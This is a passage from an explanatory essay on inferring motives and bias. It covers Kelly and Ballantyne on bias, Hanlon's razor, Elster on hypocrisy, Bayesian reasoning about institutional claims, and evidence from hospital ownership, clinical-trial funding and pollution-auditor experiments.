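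An observer should discount the filter director's word only if he has reason to believe that selling filters tends to distort people's view of the water, that nothing at her firm corrects for this, and that he has no similar stake himself. The experiments on bargainers and agents are good evidence for the first point. Ballantyne accepts that some cases are this easy, such as that of climate scientists paid by the oil industry. The other two points take some work, since the observer would have to find out, for instance, whether an outside scientist reviews the leaflets, and consider whether he himself would have to pay for new pipes if the director were right.

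Ballantyne concludes that people should hold many of their controversial views less confidently, because they can't dismiss their opponents as often as they would like. Learning about bias may even make people worse at judging opposing views. *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* describes people who used what they had learned to argue against anything they didn't like.

### Why opponents look biased

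In one experiment that Ballantyne describes, students who opposed the invasion of Iraq attributed the US president's decision more to self-interest than supporters did. Psychologists often explain such results by saying that people feel they see the world as it is. Kelly thinks people can reach the same judgement by reasoning correctly.

Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from some standard, such as accuracy or fairness. He compares a biased person to an archer whose arrows always land low and to the left, rather than one whose arrows miss in every direction. Suppose an observer and the filter director each estimate the share of dangerous taps in 20 towns, and her figure is higher every time. If the observer believes his own estimates, he has to believe that hers are too high in all 20 towns. By Kelly's definition, he then has to think she is biased, even if he has no idea what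 she does for a living. She has to think the same about him. Kelly uses this to explain why people accused of bias so often accuse their accusers in return.

This is a plausible account of what follows from disagreeing with someone, but it uses the word "biased" broadly. A review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that misleading evidence can also make people systematically wrong. People once believed that the Sun went round the Earth because that was how it looked, and it seems odd to call them biased. The director's 20 estimates could all be too high because her laboratory's equipment reads high. She would then be impartial but mistaken, so an observer who calls her biased in Kelly's sense has not said anything about her motives.

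Whether the observer may use this judgement to defend his own view is more controversial. Ballantyne rejects the reasoning in the first row of the table, and Christensen thinks that a good reason for discounting an opponent must not depend on the reasoning in dispute. Kelly is more permissive. He argues that someone who really is unbiased is generally in a stronger position than someone who is biased to resist the pressure to doubt herself, and may conclude that her opponent is biased.

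Matheson (2024), in *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question*, objects that this relies on circular reasoning that Kelly has not shown to be acceptable. He also thinks it neglects a common intuition about rationality. Many philosophers would say that someone deceived by an evil demon is as rational as a person who sees the world correctly, if their experiences are exactly alike. By the same reasoning, a biased person and an unbiased one might be equally entitled to their confidence if their situations seemed the same to them. Kelly stands by his account in *Bias Defended* (2024).

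Kelly may be right that the unbiased person is better placed, but this is little help to an observer, because the biased person will also believe that she is the unbiased one. Kelly suspects that the gap between them widens over time. People with accurate views of a topic tend to choose reliable sources, which improve their views further, while biased people tend to trust the wrong sources and become less accurate. An observer who wants to know which is happening to him needs a check that doesn't depend on his own opinion of the topic.

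### Hanlon's razor

"Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity" is a popular rule for judging other people's mistakes. Wikipedia's article *Hanlon's razor* traces the wording to Robert J. Hanlon, who contributed it to a 1980 book of jokes. Ballantyne and Ditto's *Hanlon's Razor* (2021) examines whether the rule is good advice.

They interpret both words broadly. "Malice" includes any moral defect, such as prejudice or unwarranted self-interest, and "stupidity" includes bad information, lapses of attention and circumstances that would mislead anyone. The rule applies when both kinds of explanation are plausible. An observer should then prefer the one that does not involve a moral defect, as long as it is adequate.

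One argument for Hanlon's razor is that it makes people more accurate, because they are too quick to see bad motives in their opponents. The evidence is mixed, and Ballantyne and Ditto rely partly on the shaky research on the worst-motive fallacy. But even if people do see too much malice, following the razor could make them see too little. Suppose 100 firms have each published a false safety figure, and carelessness could adequately explain each one. If 20 of the firms were lying, an observer who always follows the razor will misjudge 20, and one who always assumes the worst will misjudge 80. If 70 were lying, the first observer will misjudge 70 and the second only 30.

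Dishonest people can also exploit the rule. If regulators always accept carelessness as an explanation, a dishonest firm has good reason to look careless. Ballantyne and Ditto point out that people will often give up their reputation for competence to save the one for honesty.

A different argument is that the rule helps people get along, even when it makes them less accurate. In 2015 Joe Biden, then vice-president, told Yale students how angry he had been in the 1970s at Jesse Helms, a fellow senator who opposed a bill to help disabled people. Biden told a colleague that Helms didn't care about the disabled. The colleague replied that Helms and his wife had adopted a disabled teenager. Biden said he learned to question other politicians' judgement but not their motives, because he could not know them.

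Ballantyne and Ditto agree that such restraint can make compromise easier, but think nobody knows how reliably Hanlon's razor produces it. A person may decide that his opponent is ignorant and then blame her for her ignorance, as many people blamed those who refused to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. He may also have no idea how she formed her opinion, so he will look for an innocent mistake, fail to find one and wrongly conclude that she is wicked. Asking her how she came to her view would help more than applying the razor. Anyone who applies it also assumes that his opponent is mistaken, when the mistake may be his own.

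The razor also fits poorly with sincere but motivated justifications. If the director honestly overrates the danger from lead because she sells filters, her error involves both self-interest and poor reasoning. An observer who must choose between "malice" and "stupidity" will wrongly describe her as either a liar or a fool.

### When a false reason does good

An observer may dismiss a good argument because of a bad motive. He may also be too quick to dismiss a noble reason that he knows is insincere. The political theorist Jon Elster, who studied the assemblies that wrote the American and French constitutions, argued that giving such reasons can improve how people behave. He called this the civilising force of hypocrisy.

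In public debate, people can rarely win support for a policy by saying that it would make them richer. Elster says they look instead for an impartial equivalent, a principle that leads to the policy they want. They usually have several to choose from. Elster (2013) writes in *Securities against misrule* that one can "shop around for a principle" and then present the policy as its conclusion. He thinks people who do this are usually closer to deceiving themselves than to deceiving others.

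Two constraints keep the speaker from getting everything she wants, even if she believes none of what she says. First, she has to be consistent. If the filter director tells the town council that no amount of lead is acceptable in children's water, her critics can quote her when somebody finds that her own filters leach a little lead. Second, her principle can't fit her interests too closely. If she proposed strict limits for pipes and none for filters, everyone would see that she was protecting her firm, so she has to support a rule that goes partly against its interests.

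In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) considered the idea that people who keep talking about the common good will come to care about it, but he warned that special interests can take over the language of the general interest.

The philosopher Jesse Summers makes a related argument about sincere speakers in *Rationalizing our Way into Moral Progress* (2017). People who rationalise often believe the reasons they give and want to be consistent. A reason that played no part in someone's original decision can therefore lead her to act better later. Suppose the director gives filters to a school for the publicity, then comes to believe that she did it because poor children should have clean water. When she next considers cutting off families who are behind with their payments, she will have to face the conflict with that belief. Cushman thinks people learn from rationalising because their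 actions contain information, but on Summers's account they can improve even without such information, because they want to act consistently with the reasons they gave.

Consistency can also make people worse. The director could settle the conflict by deciding that the families are to blame for their debts. Blaming the victims in this way is one of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement. Summers's argument works only if the director finds the principle harder to give up than the money.

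A public reason binds its speaker only if someone remembers what she said and can punish her for breaking her word. That hardly seems to have happened to the companies behind the Business Roundtable's statement. The principle must also be definite enough for other people to tell when she has broken it. "Delivering value to all stakeholders" rules out less than "no lead in children's water". In a text for the Collège de France, Elster describes impartiality as too indeterminate an ideal, because it can mean counting everyone's welfare equally, favouring the worst off or protecting universal rights. A speaker who can switch between these meanings without objection is not bound by any of them.

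Her interests and her principle also have to conflict at some point. If the firm's filters never leach lead and stricter rules always increase their sales, the director can defend children's health for her whole career without giving up anything. An audience that shares her interest will not challenge her. A meeting of filter manufacturers, for example, would probably accept strict limits for pipes and none for filters.

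Even when the constraint works, it can keep relevant interests out of the discussion. Mansbridge argues in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* that self-interest has a legitimate place in public deliberation. If the council is deciding who should pay for new pipes, it needs to know what the filter firm, the water company and the residents each stand to lose, and it won't find out if they all talk only about children's health.

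Where these conditions do hold, an observer can do harm by exposing the director as a hypocrite and doing nothing more. If everyone treats her concern for children as mere marketing, nobody will expect her to act on it, and she can ignore it without consequence. The observer would do better to take her at her word in public and ask when she plans to test her own filters for lead.

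## How to infer an institution's motives from what it says and does

An observer would learn something about the filter director's motives if she had her own filters tested for lead and published the results, because someone who cared only about sales would be less likely to do that. He would learn almost nothing if she repeated that she cares about children's health, because nearly any director would say so. Bayes' rule can help him work out how much each piece of evidence should change his mind.

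### Statements that everyone makes

When an observer wants to compare two hypotheses, the most convenient version of the rule uses odds:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

*H₁* and *H₂* are two readings of an institution's motives, and *E* is the evidence. The left side is the odds after the evidence, and the last fraction is the odds before it. The middle fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is under one reading than under the other. A ratio of 4 turns even odds into 4 to 1, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

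Companies' statements about their values have a ratio close to 1. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) found that 85% of S&P 500 companies had a section on their principles on their websites. These advertised values had no significant correlation with company performance. The researchers suggest this may be because values are so easy to claim that every company claims them. A preliminary version, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), also found no correlation between the values a company advertised and those its employees, or even its managers, held.

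The 85% figure limits how much anyone could learn from such a web page. Suppose half of the companies live by their principles and all of those advertise them. For the total to reach 85%, 70% of the other companies must advertise principles too. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.7, or about 1.4, so seeing the page should raise an observer's estimate that a company lives by its principles from 50% to 59%. If both groups advertise principles equally often, the estimate should stay at 50%.

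A cynic can't count the statement against a company either, because honest firms talk about integrity just as much as firms with something to hide do.

Guiso and his colleagues got more informative results by asking employees, who, unlike visitors to a website, can see whether managers keep promises that have become inconvenient. In surveys at more than 1,000 US firms, companies whose staff considered top managers honest and ethical tended to be more productive and profitable. In case contented employees simply rated everything highly, the researchers allowed for answers to less relevant statements, such as whether the workplace was physically safe. The link remained, though it does not prove that honesty caused the profits.

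### A worked example

Suppose an institution makes a moral claim that also benefits it. The claim could be impartial, sincere but motivated, or insincere, and an observer who has no idea which gives each reading a probability of one third. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| | Impartial | Sincere but motivated | Insincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 33% | 33% | 33% |
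| *Chance that insiders would stake their own money on the claim* | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After learning that they did | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| *Chance that the institution would reverse its position if its interest reversed* | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| After learning that it did | 10% | 72% | 18% |

To get the third row, the observer multiplies each starting probability by the chance below it, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 100%. He repeats this with the second piece of evidence.

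At the filter firm, the insiders might be employees who pay full price for filters to use at home. This evidence is four times as likely if they believe the firm's claim as if they don't, but equally likely whether their belief is impartial or motivated. The same ambiguity remained with the bankers and financial advisers who invested their own money. Suppose the firm then buys the local water company, and within a year its leaflets describe tap water as perfectly safe. That is seven times as likely if the original claim was either a motivated belief or a lie as if it was an impartial belief, but it doesn't help to distinguish a motivated belief from a lie. Only a sincere but motivated belief fits both pieces of evidence well.

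The answer depends on the probabilities chosen, and people can reasonably disagree about them. If a laboratory published reassuring new results in the same year, an impartial firm might also have changed its mind. Raising the chance that it would from 0.1 to 0.4 would change the final row to 31%, 55% and 14%.

The calculation also assumes that, under any one reading, the first piece of evidence does not make the second more or less likely. Observers often make a related mistake by counting one piece of evidence several times. If ten employees bought filters because the director urged them to, their purchases are not ten separate reasons to think the firm is sincere.

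### Beliefs that no evidence can change

Some cynics have a selfish explanation for every good act. If the firm gives filters to a school, they say it wants publicity, and if it gives them anonymously, they say it expects the news to leak. A cynic who thinks a selfish firm is just as likely as an unselfish one to do each good act has set every likelihood ratio to 1, so no good act could change her mind.

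An observer who learns nothing about a firm's motives from a donation should not treat a refusal to donate as evidence that the firm is selfish, though she may think that doing so shows she is still open to evidence. If selfish and unselfish firms are equally likely to donate, they are also equally likely not to.

Suppose she is 60% sure that the firm is selfish and sees an even chance that it will donate. If a refusal would make her 75% sure, then a donation has to bring her down to 45%, because the average of the two possible results must equal her starting point:

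0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 45% = 60%

If she would go up to 75% after a refusal but stay at 60% after a donation, her average estimate would be 67.5%. She would then expect, on average, to end up more cynical than she is now, which Bayes' rule does not allow. Critcher and Dunning's participants, who saw too much self-interest in selfless acts, made a milder version of this mistake.

The cynic may well be right about a particular act. A donation publicized with photographs and a press release is weak evidence of generosity. Her belief that the firm is selfish becomes untestable only when she interprets every possible act as selfish. She can check for this by asking, before the firm acts, what an unselfish firm would do that this one would not. If she can't think of anything, her belief is not based on the firm's conduct.

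A loyal supporter can make the same mistake in the other direction. When a charity he admires misleads its donors, he blames a careless employee, and when it happens again he says the charity had to compromise to survive. If he thinks a well-meaning charity is as likely to mislead people as a self-serving one, he can't treat its honest appeals as evidence of good intentions.

### Base rates for different institutions

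The starting probabilities of one third were arbitrary, and they affect the result. With the same two pieces of evidence, an observer who began 80% sure that the institution was impartial, and divided the rest equally, would end at 48%, while one who began at 10% would end at about 2%. Ideally, an observer would start from the base rate, which is how common each kind of motive is among institutions of that type.

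People underestimate how often strangers honour their trust, but that does not mean they are too cynical about companies. A generous person can give money away for years, whereas a company that does so may lose customers to cheaper rivals or lose its investors. Companies also make similar decisions many times and can learn which choices are profitable. And people who dislike putting profit first may leave or never apply, as the doubters did in the example of a firm with high turnover.

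Groups may also behave differently from individuals even without a market. In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) reviewed laboratory experiments and concluded that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts. This does not always make groups less cooperative. The blog Healthcare Economist describes a 2023 study by Cooper and Kagel in which teams of two learned to cooperate faster than individuals in a game where each side could gain by cheating the other. The same players met repeatedly, so cooperation could be profitable in the long run. Both findings are consistent with groups being better than individuals at pursuing their interests, but neither finding came from a real company.

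Hospitals allow a more realistic comparison, because companies, charities and governments all run them in the United States. In *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, Horwitz studied more than 30 medical services at urban hospitals between 1988 and 2000. She found that the three types specialised according to how profitable the services were, and concluded that they had different objectives. The news site Healthcare Dive gives figures from her later study with Austin Nichols.

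| Who runs the hospital | How much more likely it is to offer a profitable service than an unprofitable one |
|---|---|
| A company | 31.5% |
| A charity or other nonprofit | 27.3% |
| A government | 22.2% |

For-profit hospitals were significantly less likely to offer emergency psychiatric care and addiction treatment, both of which tend to lose money. *Soft Budget Constraints and Ownership* also reports that for-profit hospitals drop services for vulnerable patients more often, after adjusting for the financial rescues that some hospitals can expect. But the differences in the table are modest, and it would be less accurate to assume that a nonprofit hospital ignores money than to assume that it behaves like a company.

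A preference for profitable services need not mean that the staff are greedy. Horwitz and Nichols (2007), in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, tested several theories of nonprofit hospitals' aims by looking at which other hospitals were nearby. If nonprofits were companies in disguise, passing their profits to senior staff, having more for-profit rivals nearby should not affect which services they offer. If they wanted to meet the whole community's needs, they should add the unprofitable services that their rivals neglect. Contrary to both predictions, nonprofits with many for-profit rivals offered more of the profitable services and fewer of the unprofitable ones.

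Horwitz and Nichols think this best fits a hospital that wants to provide as much good care as it can without going broke. When rivals take its profitable patients, it has to make up the lost income some other way. They could not rule out that some nonprofits seek profits, and hospitals may have chosen their locations for reasons that affect the comparison. If their explanation is right, a nonprofit hospital that closes its psychiatric ward may have the same aims as before but be under financial pressure.

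Public bodies can behave badly even though they have no shareholders. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) describes research by Konisky and Teodoro on more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals. Publicly owned ones were on average 9% more likely than private ones to be breaking clean-air rules, possibly because managers fear a fine less when taxpayers pay it. A public hospital can therefore be less drawn to profitable treatments than a private one but worse at controlling its pollution. An observer who looks only for a profit motive may miss the interests that matter in a public body, such as protecting its budget or avoiding blame.

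Guiso and colleagues found that employees rated managers' integrity about 0.2 of a standard deviation lower at companies listed on a stock exchange than at similar private ones. They suggest that share prices are slow to reflect the benefits of integrity, so managers who focus on the share price invest too little in integrity.

These studies give good reasons to expect more profit-seeking from a company than from a charity. But they do not measure how many companies or charities are impartial, motivated or insincere, so an observer has no reliable starting probabilities. He can try several and see whether his conclusion changes. In the worked example, the probability of "impartial" falls sharply wherever he starts, but "impartial" remains the most probable reading if he starts it at 80%.

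### Evidence that separates the readings

Observers who disagree about the starting point should look for evidence with a high likelihood ratio. Such evidence usually separates one reading from the other two, but most kinds have a well-known confound, another explanation that would produce the same evidence.

| Evidence | What it helps to separate | Usual confound |
|---|---|---|
| A costly act that fits the claim | Insincere from the other two | The act may pay for itself through sales or reputation |
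| A statement against the institution's interest | Impartial from the other two | The institution may be buying trust, or admitting something that was about to come out |
| A commitment made before anyone knew whom it would favour | Impartial from the other two | Someone may have guessed, or left the wording vague |
| Private records | Insincere from the other two | Staff write to get approval, and opponents choose which records to publish |
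| Behaviour after incentives change | Impartial from the other two | New evidence or new managers may have arrived at the same time |

An act that looks costly can be profitable. *Charitable Motives and Bidding in Charity Auctions* reports that auctions that gave 25% of their revenue to charity brought in more net revenue than auctions that gave nothing, because bidders paid higher prices. A seller who cared only about money might therefore have donated just as much. A donation is evidence of an unselfish motive only if it is larger than a purely selfish institution would make.

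Fioretti (2022), in *Caring or Pretending to Care?*, studied a company that auctions celebrities' belongings and donates part of the proceeds. He used a model of how donations affected its revenue and costs to calculate the most profitable amount to give, and found that the company gave more. An ordinary profit-seeking firm would give as much only if someone subsidised 58% of what it spent on good causes. The estimate is only as good as the model, but it is evidence that this company did not treat charity purely as marketing.

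Reputation is a harder confound, because it can make a selfish institution behave well for years. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analyses situations in which one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. An untrustworthy person can benefit from giving accurate information for a long time, then exploiting the trust this has earned when enough is at stake.

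Suppose the filter firm's reputation is worth $10 million to it, and it would lose that reputation if customers caught it hiding a fault. If the firm expects to be caught, it would admit a fault that costs $2 million to fix, whether it is selfish or honest. If the repair would cost $30 million, only an honest firm would admit the fault. A long record of admitting small faults is therefore poor evidence about what the firm will do when it discovers a large one.

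A statement against interest is useful because the speaker's bias can't explain it. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) describes trials that compared two antidepressants, Effexor and Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the two Wyeth trials in which Effexor did not do better deserve more weight than any two in which it did. An admission deserves less credit if it does the speaker little harm. To get customers to trust what it says about lead, the filter firm might admit that its packaging is wasteful.

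Commitments work best when people make them before they know what will be convenient. Medical researchers can preregister a trial by publicly recording their plans at the start, and a group of leading medical journals has required this since 2005. Oostrom found that drugs gained less from their makers' sponsorship after the rule came in. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, found that among drug trials that nobody had preregistered, suspiciously many results fell just on the favourable side of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Researchers who preregister may be more careful anyway, so the comparison does not show how much the commitment itself achieved. The filter firm could similarly announce, before testing any taps, how much lead it would consider dangerous.

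An institution that reverses its position when its incentives change usually reveals more about its motives than one that doesn't. Financial advisers kept buying expensive funds after they had stopped earning commissions, so a belief can outlast the interest that may have encouraged it. The filter firm might keep warning people about lead out of habit for years after buying the water company, so its warnings wouldn't prove that it was impartial. In *Social Responsibility and Firm's Objectives* (2020), an earlier version of his study, Fioretti also used a change in the auction company's financing to help show that it valued donations as well as profits.

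### Acting without a verdict on motives

Observers will often lack this kind of evidence, but they may not need it. Suppose a town council must decide whether to pay $5,000 for an independent test of the water. If the director's warning is false, residents will waste $200,000 on filters unless the test reveals it. The test is worth buying if there is more than a 2.5% chance that she is wrong:

5,000 / 200,000 = 2.5%

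The council should probably order the test whatever the director's motives, because even an impartial director might have relied on a faulty laboratory. But it would need an opinion about her motives if it planned to rely on her for years without checking.

Readers of industry-funded research can also allow for bias without accusing anyone. Oostrom compared trials that tested the same combinations of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial, so a reader who knew nothing else about a sponsored trial could take about a third off the drug's reported benefit. Most of the difference arose because companies were more likely to publish trials that favoured their drugs. Oostrom found no evidence that companies had designed the trials to produce favourable results. The published trials as a group therefore exaggerated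 the drugs' benefits, though each trial may have been conducted and reported honestly.

This discount is an average, and it would be too large for many preregistered trials. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* describes an experiment in which industry sponsorship made doctors less willing to believe a trial's findings, however good its methods were. Doctors who do this will undervalue good research. They would do better to ask whether the company registered the trial in advance and published all its results.

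Appeals to conscience are less promising, because people who are sincerely biased will think they have nothing to correct. Dana's *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest* cites a survey in which 61% of trainee doctors said drug companies' promotions did not influence them, but only 16% said this of other doctors. In another study, drug companies sponsored 20 doctors to attend seminars. All but one denied beforehand that this would affect what they prescribed, yet their hospital's use of the companies' drugs increased afterwards.

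Like Moore and colleagues, MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* blames most auditing failures on unconscious bias. It argues that neither moral appeals nor the distant threat of punishment will prevent this bias, and therefore recommends changing the relationship between auditors and the companies that hire them. The options it mentions include rotation, which requires companies to change auditors periodically, and having an outside body appoint auditors or set their fees.

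*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested some of these ideas on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's regulator and 473 industrial plants. The law already required each plant to hire an auditor every year and barred audit firms from inspecting the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences.

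These safeguards had not worked. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at plants under the old system and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. Rotating auditors does little to help if the plant also chooses the next one, because a reputation for leniency will still bring in work.

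The researchers put about half of the plants under a new system for two years. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. Under this system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

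Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the results do not depend on having found more honest auditors. Many of the false reports were probably lies, because plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than proper measurements would usually have cost. Changing who chooses and pays the auditors is much the same remedy as for the accountants in the American article, even though those accountants were supposedly sincere and these auditors often were not.

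Duflo and her colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they could not be certain which ones mattered. Random assignment might achieve little unless someone also checked the readings, and auditors might stay lenient despite the checks if plants could still reward them with more work. The researchers also raised the money for the central fund themselves. A permanent scheme would have to collect it from the plants without letting them decide which auditors received it.
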